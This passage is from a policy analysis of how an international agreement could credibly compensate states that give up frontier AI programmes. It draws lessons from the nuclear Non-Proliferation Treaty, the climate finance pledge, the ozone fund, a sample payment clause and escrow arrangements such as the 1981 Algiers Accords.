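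Medicines and other finished goods fall in between. A shipment of pills lasts until it is used up or expires. If the state also has the recipe, a factory and a supply of ingredients, it can keep making them whatever the laboratory does, though it would still miss the next discovery. A government that fears a cut-off may therefore prefer the recipe for one good medicine to a promise to supply ten.

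### Dependence and coercion

Some benefits leave the recipient worse off when they stop than if they had never started. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries could come to rely on foreign AI for growth and public services, and that the supplier could then threaten to revoke access unless they adopted certain policies. Suppose access is worth 10 a year to a state, but losing it suddenly would do another 40 in harm because its hospitals and tax offices no longer employ the people who used to do the work. The state would accept almost any demand that did it less than 50 in harm, so the laboratory's owners could recover much more than they had given.

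Dennis and colleagues describe another form of coercion, which can begin before the agreement does. Powerful states could restrict trade in technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to ease the restrictions as a benefit. A negotiator should therefore compare any offer with what the state would have received without the restrictions.

However, the supplier has a legitimate reason to want benefits it can withdraw. If a renouncing state secretly reopens its programme, cutting off its access is a much milder response than bombing a data centre. Dennis and colleagues themselves list tying benefits to safety rules as a reason to share them. But a supplier that can cut off access to punish cheating can also do so to extract trade concessions, and there is no technical way to allow only the first use. The recipient can probably best protect itself by holding enough in reserve to refuse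 an improper demand for a while.

### What Article IV promised

The nearest precedent is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), under which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons. The parties affirmed in the preamble that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, including by-products of weapons research, should be available to all of them. They committed in Article IV to facilitating "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop such uses, especially in states without nuclear weapons and with due consideration for poorer regions. The article does not specify quantities, dates or suppliers.

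Article V shows that a more definite promise can also disappoint. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. The parties therefore promised that states without nuclear weapons would receive the benefits of peaceful explosions without discrimination, at the lowest possible price and with no charge for research. No state ever received such a service, because the technique proved dirty and uneconomic. A state that accepts a specific AI product as its reward also risks choosing something that turns out to be useless.

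Scholars and governments disagree about whether Article IV promised states peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?*, an essay published by a London think tank after the treaty's 2026 review conference, describes a real exchange, in which states gave up nuclear weapons for peaceful technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, calls the same idea a "grand bargain". The United States has taken a narrower view. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* sets out the American position that any right to benefits depends on meeting the treaty's non-proliferation duties. According to European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York*, American diplomats argued in 2026 that the treaty is primarily a non-proliferation instrument, while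 many other countries regard peaceful technology, disarmament and non-proliferation as equally important.

The history supports the sceptics more than the word "bargain" suggests. The United States began offering civil nuclear help in 1953, long before there was a treaty to sign. Many governments also had a good reason to sign apart from reactors, since the treaty restrained their neighbours. And India, which never signed, won an exemption from the main suppliers' export rules in 2008. Because a state could get civil nuclear help without renouncing weapons, it is hard to see that help as the reward for renouncing them.

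Stafford and Trager think that civil assistance was probably important in persuading countries such as Egypt to forgo nuclear weapons. Egypt ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, when it hoped to buy reactors from the West. The promise of assistance may well have helped to persuade it, but construction of its first nuclear power station did not begin until 2022. The builders are Russian, and Egypt is paying for the station with the help of a large Russian loan.

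### Whether civil aid spread the bomb

India's first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, contained plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that states receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) attributes the danger to a narrower class of help, such as bomb designs and the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Part of the correlation may also exist because governments that already want a bomb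 have good reason to ask for a reactor.

Nicholas Miller was more reassuring in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that such programmes increase a state's technical ability but also attract foreign attention and make sanctions more damaging, because a country with reactors usually needs foreign fuel and parts.

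Miller's explanation is a problem for a renouncing state. If he is right, civil nuclear aid was fairly safe partly because suppliers could cut it off. The provider in an AI agreement could cite his research as a reason to offer remote access and refuse to hand over copies of its models. Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's results would also make it reluctant to share knowledge. It has even more reason for caution than nuclear suppliers did, because reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while a team with an unlocked model can start removing its safeguards the same day.

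### Article IV after the 2026 conference

When the treaty's parties met in New York in April and May 2026 for their regular review, they were still arguing about what Article IV entitles states to. In an automatic transcript of one session published by the United Nations (2026), the British delegate denies that the treaty gives states a standalone right to enrich uranium. Iran's delegate rejects any conditions on peaceful uses and notes that the treaty sets no limit on enrichment. China and Cameroon complain about export controls, which Canada, Norway and Japan defend as building the trust that nuclear trade requires.

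Cameroon's delegate proposed that any measure limiting the right to peaceful technology be justified under the treaty and periodically reviewed by all parties. This would have given recipients a procedure for challenging a refusal, which Article IV still lacks after more than half a century.

The conference ended without an agreed document, as its predecessors had in 2015 and 2022. Article IV was not to blame. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes the conference president as saying that a sentence forbidding Iran ever to seek nuclear weapons was "a very important reason" for the impasse. The treaty's 191 parties remain bound by it, as a senior UN official stressed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, warns against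 taking much comfort from this, because treaties draw their strength from political authority as well as their text. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still counted peaceful uses among the areas of dispute.

Iran's experience also bears on the choice between remote access and a copy at home. The United States and Israel attacked nuclear facilities that Iran had placed under international inspection. Iran's delegate told the conference that the treaty rests on an assurance that nobody will attack peaceful nuclear sites. Iran was a poor test of that assurance, since the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had found it in breach of its inspection agreement and it had enriched uranium far beyond the needs of power stations. Even so, the attacks suggest a risk in keeping model copies in a declared data centre.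 A state would still have the copies if a provider cancelled its account, but inspectors would know where they were, and an air strike could destroy them.

### Tarapur and India's fuel reserve

Under an agreement signed in 1963, the United States helped build two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the reactors needed for 30 years. India agreed to use only American fuel there. It accepted inspections at Tarapur, but it did not renounce nuclear weapons, and it later refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

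The 1974 test turned the US government against the arrangement. In 1978 Congress passed a law that banned nuclear exports to states without recognised nuclear arsenals unless they accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites. India refused. The law applied to existing contracts after a grace period, so Congress had in effect added a condition to a 15-year-old promise. President Carter still approved a shipment in 1980, against the advice of the American nuclear regulator. The House of Representatives voted to stop it, but the Senate let it through by two votes.

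The United States and India settled the dispute over Tarapur's fuel in 1982 by agreeing that France would supply it instead. India had some leverage by then, mainly because the spent fuel it still held was dangerous. The spent fuel contained plutonium, and Indian officials argued that an American default would release India from its obligations, including the restrictions on extracting the plutonium. China and Russia later supplied fuel too, and the reactors kept running.

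India remembered the episode when it negotiated a new civil nuclear agreement with the United States, signed in 2008. The United States promised to support India's effort to build a strategic fuel reserve to guard against disruption over the lifetime of its reactors. If supply failed anyway, the two governments would jointly convene friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore it. India also stated in its inspection agreement with the IAEA that it might take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped.

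American politicians weakened the promise almost at once. Congress had already declared in 2006 that any fuel reserve should be no larger than reasonable operating needs. President Bush then told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments, which the agreement did not make legally binding. India still signed, and it could take that risk because it was keeping its weapons and the reactors that served them.

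Tarapur is therefore weak evidence about how a state providing benefits would treat one that had renounced its programme and kept its word. The United States thought India had done neither, and could reasonably argue that India's nuclear test had changed the deal. But the case shows how a legislature can stop deliveries that an earlier government promised, and why India, after that experience, wanted a physical stockpile of fuel.

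A renouncing state would also have fewer options than India, which used the time its fuel reserve gave it to find other suppliers, including France. Under an agreement that allows only one international laboratory, no other country could replace the laboratory as a supplier. A reserve of medicines or model copies would therefore give the state time only to adapt, negotiate or restart its own programme.

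### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has tried to make such reserves available to states that cannot build their own. Its board approved a fuel bank in 2010, partly to reassure governments that they could rely on imported fuel instead of building enrichment plants. Donors contributed about $150 million, including $50 million raised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The bank opened at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It holds about 90 tonnes, enough for one full load of a typical large reactor. States do not have to give up their right to enrich uranium to use the bank.

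The IAEA owns the uranium in its fuel bank, so an unhappy supplier cannot recall it. A state may buy from the bank if a disruption has cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force, with no unresolved questions before the IAEA's board, and it must pay the market price. The head of the IAEA decides whether a request meets these conditions. India would probably not have qualified during the Tarapur dispute, because it did not accept inspections at all its sites.

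No state drew on the bank in its first five years, perhaps because its existence discourages suppliers from cutting anyone off, or perhaps because the ordinary market worked. The bank's protection is also limited because it stores uranium as a chemical compound, which a specialised manufacturer must turn into fuel assemblies before a reactor can use it. If that manufacturer is in the country that caused the disruption, a state that draws on the bank gains less than it hoped.

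An AI reserve would have a similar problem with chips. Somebody would also have to keep adding new models, because a model stored for ten years might be nearly worthless beside the laboratory's latest one, whereas enriched uranium stored in 2019 is just as useful in 2029. The paying side could stop adding new models.

### Why the lasting benefits are often dangerous

The benefits that are hardest to withdraw are often the ones that best preserve a state's ability to build dangerous AI. A state would keep technical knowledge, chips and unrestricted model copies even if the promise of benefits were broken, and all of these would help it restart its programme. Dennis and colleagues warn that some forms of sharing make it practically impossible to recall widely spread capabilities if a safety problem appears. They also worry that having more developers at the frontier would increase the pressure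 to skip safety tests. An agreement meant to prevent these risks cannot simply provide whatever benefits recipients would find most secure.

Some benefits are hard to cut off once delivered, and they deserve more attention from negotiators than they have received. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow applications in fields such as health and farming, because these carry relatively little risk. Power lines, fibre-optic cables, laboratories and drug recipes remain in the country that receives them. If a general model designs a medicine, the AI laboratory can hand over the recipe and keep the model, which might design a pathogen just as readily.

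These safer benefits have limited value. If most of the gains from AI come from general-purpose systems that automate large parts of the economy, a state that receives only good cables and drug recipes will miss most of them. As a compromise, the laboratory could provide its newest models remotely and release each one for the state to run itself after a delay, perhaps two generations later, when testers know more about its faults. In a dispute, the state would then lose access to the newest models but keep older ones that were still useful. The side providing the benefits would have to judge whether even an old model was safe to release, and release would become harder to justify as the models improved.

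The right mix of revocable and lasting benefits depends on why the state closed its programme. A government that mainly feared a catastrophe should accept more revocable benefits, since it has its own reasons not to want dangerous knowledge to spread. A government that closed a strong programme under pressure will want benefits it can keep, but it is also the government to which the providers will be least willing to give them.

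### Whether markets would spread the benefits anyway

An economist might object that none of this needs a treaty, because AI companies want customers and software crosses borders cheaply. Dennis and colleagues take the objection seriously, noting that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded openly available models such as Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and that the cost of using leading models had been falling. Affordability was still a problem when they wrote, though falling prices would gradually solve it. Moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly income per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

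The objection is strong because ordinary trade passes the payment test without any threat. A laboratory that sells at a profit gains from delivering, so it has a reason to continue even if the customer has no leverage.

The price of AI services could rise under the agreement, because those falling costs and free downloads came from competition between developers, and the agreement would close all but one of them. Suppose an AI service is worth 100 to a state and costs 5 to provide. Competition might push the price down to 6, leaving the state a gain of 94. A single laboratory could charge 90, leaving the state a gain of 10. The state would still have access, but 84 of its gain would go to the laboratory. A promise to sell at close to cost would therefore be valuable to the state, but the laboratory would gain 84 by breaking it.

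Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a close historical parallel. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps for difficult births. They sold their services but hid the instrument, so paying patients benefited while nobody else could copy it. They had customers throughout, and the market did not force them to share the design. More than a century later, a Flemish surgeon published a similar one, and forceps became standard practice within a decade. Volvo, by contrast, opened its patent on the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let every other carmaker use it.

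Governments can also block profitable sales. Dennis and colleagues cite US export controls on advanced chips, which made American companies lose sales, and they expect states to resist sharing most strongly when AI matters most strategically. The economist is right about older models that anyone can already download, and a renouncing state should not count access to them as compensation. The promise has to cover the newest systems, for which the laboratory would have no competitors and its owners would have the strongest reasons to refuse a sale.

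## Writing a promise whose breach can be shown

A well-chosen benefit gives a state little protection if nobody can establish whether it has arrived. Rich countries, for example, promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by a set deadline, yet donors, charities and economists still disagree about how much they really provided. The draft AI agreements specify neither an amount nor a deadline.

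### The 2009 wording

A group of leaders drafted the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) at that year's conference of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate about global warming. In paragraph 8, developed countries commit to "a goal of mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020 for the needs of developing countries, from "a wide variety of sources, public and private".

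The wording of the Copenhagen Accord's $100 billion pledge weakens the obligation in several ways. Developed countries commit to a "goal", which is only a promise to try. "Mobilizing" lets them count private investment attracted by their own spending, and "jointly" means that no single country owes a particular sum. The commitment also applies "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions", so a donor could argue that recipients had not cut their emissions enough, and the accord has no test for settling the argument. The same paragraph promises "new and additional" funding, both in general and for a smaller sum due in 2010–2012, but the sentence about the $100 billion does not repeat the phrase.

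Several countries objected to the accord, so the conference only took note of it. Governments formally adopted the goal in Cancún a year later, and in Paris in 2015 they extended it to 2025.

### The yearly totals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has kept the best-known accounts since 2015. Its *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024) covers the first ten years, and its *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) adds two more.

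| Year | Total, $ billion | Private investment within it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 52.4 | 12.8 |
| 2014 | 61.8 | 16.7 |
| 2015 | no total | no figure |
| 2016 | 58.5 | 10.1 |
| 2017 | 71.6 | 14.5 |
| 2018 | 79.9 | 14.7 |
| 2019 | 80.4 | 14.4 |
| 2020 | 83.3 | 13.1 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 14.4 |
| 2022 | 115.9 | 21.9 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | 22.9 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | 30.5 |

The first two totals are hard to compare with the rest because the method changed in 2015. Donors missed the 2020 deadline by $16.7 billion and first passed the target in 2022. Nearly half of that year's increase came from development banks such as the World Bank. The latest increase came entirely from private investors. Public finance fell by 2.6% in 2024, to $101.6 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026).

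Arguably, donors kept this promise late. Mitchell and Wickstead (2024), in *Has the $100 Billion Climate Goal Been Reached?*, suggest treating the shortfalls of 2020 and 2021, which totalled $27.1 billion, as arrears to be repaid from any later surplus. On the OECD's figures, the surpluses of 2022 and 2023 totalled $48.7 billion, so donors had cleared the arrears by the end of 2023.

But nobody had indexed the promise to inflation. Adjusted for US consumer prices, the $136.7 billion of 2024 was worth a little under $94 billion in 2009 dollars, so by that measure donors had still not reached the target fifteen years after setting it.

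### What the negotiators left open

When the total fell $16.7 billion short in 2020, no particular donor owed the missing money. Every donor could say that it had done its part and that others had not. Even the list of donors is uncertain, because the Paris Agreement does not define "developed countries". The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* uses its own list, which includes every member of the European Union. Qatar, Singapore and South Korea appear among the developing countries, so they owe nothing towards the goal.

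The accord is just as vague about who should receive the money. Between 2022 and 2024 the total grew by 18%, but according to the OECD the amount for low-income countries fell from $11.1 billion to $9.6 billion. A poor country could receive less each year while donors exceeded their target, and it would have no claim against anyone. A state that gives up its frontier AI programme and accepts a share of "benefits for all parties" would be in the same position.

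The accord promised that donors' accounting would be "rigorous, robust and transparent" but left the rules for later and did not say who would do it. The OECD took on the accounting at the donors' request. It relies largely on what they report, though it checks the data and publishes its methods. When one provider's figures for 2023 and 2024 were missing, the OECD estimated them from other aid statistics.

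The accounts are also slow to appear. Figures for 2021 came out in November 2023, and the OECD expects none for 2025, the last year of the pledge, before 2027. A delay like that would be far more damaging in an AI agreement. In the earlier worked example, a state's chance of catching up fell by three-quarters in two years, so a state that waited that long for the accounts would lose most of its leverage before it could prove a default.

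Finally, the accord sets no penalty for a shortfall. In 2021, as it became obvious that they had missed the deadline, donors published a delivery plan and projected that they would reach the target in 2023. They owed no interest on the missing money, and recipients gained no right to withhold anything in return.

### One loan, two totals

The largest dispute is over loans. Suppose a government lends a poor country $100 million for a sea wall. The borrower pays 3% interest each year and returns the $100 million after ten years. It could otherwise have borrowed at 5%.

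At face value, the loan adds $100 million to climate finance. The part that is a gift, which accountants call the grant equivalent, is the $100 million minus today's value of the repayments, discounted at the 5% interest rate the borrower would have paid elsewhere. The ten interest payments of $3 million are worth $23.2 million today, and the final repayment of $100 million is worth $61.4 million. Together they are worth $84.6 million, so the grant equivalent is $15.4 million.

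The result depends heavily on the interest rate used. At 9%, the rate that the OECD's aid statisticians use for the poorest countries, the same loan contains a gift of $38.5 million. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Short Changed 2024 update* (2024) shows results under both the OECD's standard method, which Oxfam considers flawed, and Oxfam's own stricter method.

Suppose the wall also carries a road, so climate protection is only one of its purposes. Mitchell and Wickstead report that most donors count between 30% and 50% of such a project as climate finance. A generous accountant could then report $50 million and a strict one $4.6 million (30% of $15.4 million), without either breaking any rule in the accord.

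Only the gift element of the loan, $15.4 million of the $100 million, compensates a state for what it has given up. If the state's programme was worth $100 million, this loan would pay for less than a sixth of it. There are still reasons to count the loan at face value. A hundred million dollars builds a wall that $15.4 million would not, and a country that nobody else will lend to may value the loan well above its gift element.

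### Three organisations' answers

The same choices, repeated over thousands of projects, produce very different national and global totals. For 2022, the OECD's total can be compared with those from Oxfam and the Center for Global Development, the think tank where Mitchell and Wickstead work.

| Who counted | What they counted | 2022, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Public finance at face value, export credits and private investment | 115.9 |
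| Mitchell and Wickstead | The same items, estimated from earlier data | 106.8 |
| Mitchell and Wickstead | Growth in all climate and development finance since 2009 | 67.2 |
| Oxfam | Grant equivalent, adjusted for how far projects concern climate | about 28 |

Mitchell and Wickstead agreed that donors had met the target on the OECD's definition, then asked how much of the money was new. Total climate and development finance had grown by $67.2 billion since 2009, or 63% of their estimate of climate finance, so donors had found the other 37% by redirecting or relabelling existing aid. If "new" means a greater effort relative to income, none of the money was new, because the total had fallen from 0.45% to 0.44% of donors' national income.

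Oxfam Aotearoa's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) estimates the real value of climate finance in 2024 at $33 billion to $45 billion, against the reported $137 billion. About $69 billion of that year's public finance came as loans, many on market terms. Part of the gap is private investment, which Oxfam excludes and which costs donor governments little.

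These organisations mostly agree about the underlying payments. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Short Changed 2026 Update* (2026) states that it does not dispute the technical quality of the OECD's work. The organisations disagree about what donors promised, and better accounting cannot settle that because the negotiators never decided it.

An AI laboratory would have even more room to choose a flattering measure. In the earlier example, it cost 5 to provide a service that a monopoly could sell for 90. If the laboratory promised $9 billion a year in "AI benefits" and could value access to its models at its own prices, it could keep the promise by spending $500 million. It could double the reported benefit by doubling its prices.

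### The successor goal and the American exit

In 2024, governments meeting in Baku agreed on a new climate finance goal for 2026–2035. It calls for at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and asks "all actors" to help raise total finance to at least $1.3 trillion a year. The amounts are larger than before, but the goal still doesn't set how much each country must contribute, and it is now harder to tell who owes the money. The first official assessment of progress is due in 2028.

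The United States has since left most of the system. Argus Media's *US rescinds UN climate fund pledges* (2025) reports that Presidents Obama and Biden pledged about $6 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the UNFCCC's main fund, and delivered $2 billion. President Trump's administration cancelled the rest in early 2025. The United States withdrew from the fund and gave up its board seat in January 2026, as the Green Climate Fund (2026) confirmed. It left the Paris Agreement the same month, and its membership of the UNFCCC ends on 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice of withdrawal, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

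The wording of the goal made this shift more damaging. If the treaty had assigned each donor a share, the other donors and the recipients would at least know how much money the American exit had removed. Instead, the goal remains $300 billion, the largest economy among the expected donors contributes nothing, and no other government owes more.

Other donors have become hesitant too. Many used to pledge spending several years ahead, and most of those pledges ran to 2025. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that only five countries had made new ones, and that pledged public finance had fallen from around $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. Germany, France and Japan had made none. Governments can spend money without pledging it first, so payments will probably fall by less than pledges. Still, Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025*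 (2025), written with the aid group CARE, estimated that aid cuts might reduce public climate finance to $73–79 billion in 2025.

COP31, the UNFCCC's conference in Antalya in November 2026, did little to strengthen the promise. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposed pact, which had no clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Money was probably not the main obstacle. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the collapse on the European Union's demands about fossil fuels. They say many poorer countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

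Seventeen years after Copenhagen, governments agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 discussing how to deliver climate finance. Palmuu (2026) reports in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* that developed countries secured wording that the talks should be "non-punitive and non-prescriptive". Raman (2026) reports in *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1* that developing countries had asked for a discussion of how donors should divide the cost.

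Under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall" provide financial resources to developing countries, and the International Court of Justice advised in 2025 that this is a legal obligation. According to CARE, the court also said they must provide enough for the agreement's aims to be met. But Article 9.1 sets no amount, and the goals that do set amounts bind no individual country. A recipient can therefore show that a donor has a duty, or that donors together missed a target, but it would struggle to show that a particular donor had failed to pay a particular sum.

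### The ozone fund

Governments had written a much better promise before they met in Copenhagen. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. India and China stayed out at first. They used few CFCs per person but expected to use many more, and they did not want to buy expensive substitutes to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. Their growing industries could have cancelled out much of the other countries' cuts.

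In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund to persuade large developing countries to join. The United States opposed a separate fund until shortly before the meeting. The first budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if those countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund's rules settle most of the questions that the climate negotiators left open. Under Article 10 of the amended protocol, each rich country must pay a bill based on the United Nations scale of assessments, which divides the UN's own budget mainly by national income. The money must be additional to other transfers, and the fund must cover "all agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra expense of giving up the chemicals.

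If a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new equipment, and $300,000 of that buys extra capacity it would have wanted anyway, the incremental cost is $700,000. Arguments about such figures are common. To settle them, the parties maintain a list of eligible costs, and an executive committee with seven members from each side approves the projects. If the committee cannot reach consensus, it needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each side, so donors cannot reduce the sum alone.

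Every three years a panel of experts estimates how much developing countries will need, and the parties negotiate the next budget. For 2024–2026 they agreed on $965 million, about twice the previous figure, as the protocol began to restrict another group of chemicals. The fund's treasurer regularly publishes how much each country has paid and how much it still owes.

The protocol also links the two sides' duties. Under Article 5, developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and the transfer of technology. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country until they decide what to do.

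Donors have delivered well over nine-tenths of the contributions due since 1991. Much of the early shortfall came from Russia and other formerly communist countries whose economies had collapsed. Developing countries stopped almost all production and use of CFCs by their 2010 deadline. Future payments are not guaranteed, because the American contribution, for example, still depends on Congress approving the money.

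### How far the two cases apply to AI

The ozone fund did better than the climate pledge partly because it was better drafted, but also because it was cheap and chemical companies in rich countries were ready to sell substitutes. The fund's current budget is about $320 million a year, while the new climate goal is almost a thousand times larger.

More importantly, the donors' reason to pay lasted, so *H* stayed above *C* in the payment test. CFCs are easy to make, and a factory in India or China could have kept producing them or started again at any point. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists traced most of the increase to eastern China. A donor that stopped contributing in 2000 would have risked more skin cancer among its own citizens.

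Developing countries also had a ten-year grace period before most of their ozone duties applied, so the money arrived while they still had something to withhold. A state that had given up its frontier AI programme would have less to withhold. A right to suspend its duties, like the one in Article 5, would help only if it could still resume frontier AI work.

Unlike states that give up frontier AI programmes under an agreement, developing countries had not surrendered a programme in exchange for the $100 billion climate pledge. The accord committed them to little more than "meaningful" action that they would largely define themselves. When the money came late, they lost income they were counting on but kept their power stations and their freedom to build more. Donors may have paid slowly partly because they were getting nothing definite in return.

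If the promised money never came, a state that had given up its programme would have lost both. Other governments might judge that default more harshly, especially those considering whether to close their own programmes, and this would do more damage to the paying side's reputation. However, the climate pledge shows how easily vague wording can spare a defaulter that damage, because governments have to agree that a default has occurred before they can punish it.

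Rich countries also anticipated that others would cite the ozone fund as a precedent. The end of Article 10 states that the fund does not prejudge future arrangements on other environmental issues. A negotiator who proposes assessed contributions for AI would probably meet the same resistance.

### A sample clause

The following clause is an invented example for an agreement between one renouncing state and a laboratory controlled by two other states, A and B. It combines a fixed minimum with a simple revenue-linked payment.

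1. By 31 March of each year from 2031 to 2060, the Laboratory shall pay the Renouncing State $2 billion or 1% of its gross revenue in the previous calendar year, whichever is greater. The $2 billion shall rise each year with the United States consumer price index.
2. Gross revenue means all income that the Laboratory and the companies it controls receive from customers, licensees and governments, before costs and taxes. Services that they supply to State A or State B at a discount count at the price that other customers pay.
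3. Only money that reaches the Renouncing State's account counts as payment. Loans, export credits, private investment and access to AI models do not count. Other goods count only if the Renouncing State accepted them, and their price, in writing before delivery.
4. If the Laboratory has not paid in full by 31 March, State A shall pay 60% of the shortfall and State B 40% by 30 April. Neither may withhold its share because the other has not paid.
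5. An auditor whom the Laboratory and the Renouncing State appoint jointly shall certify the revenue by 28 February and the payments received by 7 May. If they have not agreed on an auditor by 1 December, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration shall choose one. If the Laboratory does not open its books, the amount due is the previous year's amount plus 25%.
6. Any shortfall that the auditor certifies bears interest at 10% a year from 31 March. A state that has not paid its share loses its vote on the Laboratory's board until it does. If any of the shortfall remains after 90 days, the Renouncing State may suspend its duties under this agreement without the consent of any other party.
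7. A state that withdraws from this agreement still owes its share of every shortfall that arises in the following ten years.

Suppose the laboratory earns $600 billion in 2034. It owes $6 billion by 31 March 2035 but pays only $4 billion. State A then owes $1.2 billion of the shortfall and State B owes $800 million. State A pays on time, but State B doesn't. On 7 May the auditor certifies that State B owes $800 million, and the debt grows by about $219,000 a day. Five weeks after the first missed payment, every government can see who broke the promise and by how much. Under the climate pledge, recipients waited about two years for a figure, and it didn't identify who had fallen short.

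The clause does not require the money to be "new and additional" because most states with a frontier programme receive little foreign aid that a payer could relabel as its contribution. A poorer state should ask for a baseline based on the aid it already receives. If a payer gave it $300 million a year before the agreement and later cut this to $100 million, the auditor could deduct the $200 million difference from the payer's contribution. Payers would object, with some justice, that they might have cut the aid anyway.

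The seventh paragraph is a response to the American withdrawals, since a government that can leave on a year's notice has in effect promised only a year of payments. A hostile successor might ignore the paragraph, but it would then be refusing to pay a debt instead of exercising a right to leave, which could matter to its own courts and creditors.

The clause makes a default visible but does not force the states that owe money to pay it. Interest of $219,000 a day would hardly trouble a state that owns part of a laboratory earning $600 billion a year. If State A and State B defaulted together, they would formally lose their votes but might keep running the laboratory anyway.

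A clause this definite is also hard to get signed. Vague wording let the Copenhagen negotiators announce a large number that few of their legislatures would have approved as a binding commitment. If the paying side insists on concessions, the renouncing state should probably accept a smaller amount before it gives up the named debtors or the independent auditor. It could then prove that a named debtor had failed to pay $1 billion, whereas with a joint goal of $6 billion it might argue for years about whether the money had arrived.

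## Placing assets in escrow

An auditor can prove that a state owes $800 million but have no way to collect it. Escrow addresses this by taking assets out of the paying side's control before anyone knows whether it will want to pay.

### How escrow works

Suppose the laboratory in the sample clause places a $10 billion deposit with a foreign central bank, the custodian, when the agreement starts. The parties also agree on a release condition (a missed payment) and a judge of that condition (the auditor). When State B fails to pay its $800 million, the auditor certifies the shortfall and the custodian sends that sum to the renouncing state. State B cannot block the transfer, because the custodian acts on the auditor's certificate alone. The paying side then has, say, 90 days to refill the deposit to $10 billion. If it makes every payment until the agreement ends, it gets the deposit back.

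The deposit may be too small, the custodian may freeze it for its own reasons, the judge may be slow, or the paying side may refuse to refill it. Two cases from the past half-century, one between the United States and Iran and one in Chad, show several of these failures with billions of dollars at stake.

### $8 billion for 52 hostages

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and President Carter froze the Iranian government's assets in American banks. By January 1981 both governments were ready to exchange the remaining 52 hostages for the money, but neither trusted the other enough to go first. Algeria, the mediator, set out a solution in its *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), part of the Algiers Accords.

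The United States acted first, but the assets did not go directly to Iran. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York transferred Iranian cash, securities and about 1.6 million ounces of gold to the Bank of England, which held them in the name of the Algerian central bank. Once the total reached $7.955 billion, Iran had to let the hostages leave immediately. When the Algerian government certified that all 52 had left safely, its central bank would tell the Bank of England to release the assets.

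Until then, either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice. If the notice ran out with the hostages still in Iran, the assets went back to the United States. If the United States gave notice but Iran freed the hostages within the 72 hours, the assets were still released to Iran, so the United States could not cancel at the last moment to get the hostages back and keep the assets.

Iran received only about $2.87 billion of the sum at once. The Bank of England sent $3.667 billion to New York to repay loans that groups of banks had made to Iran, and kept $1.418 billion in escrow until Iran and the banks had settled their other debts.

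The hostages left Iran on 20 January 1981, the day Ronald Reagan succeeded Carter. The exchange survived the change of government because the hostages and most of the money had moved before the new president could reconsider. His administration did review the rest of the accords before deciding to honour them.

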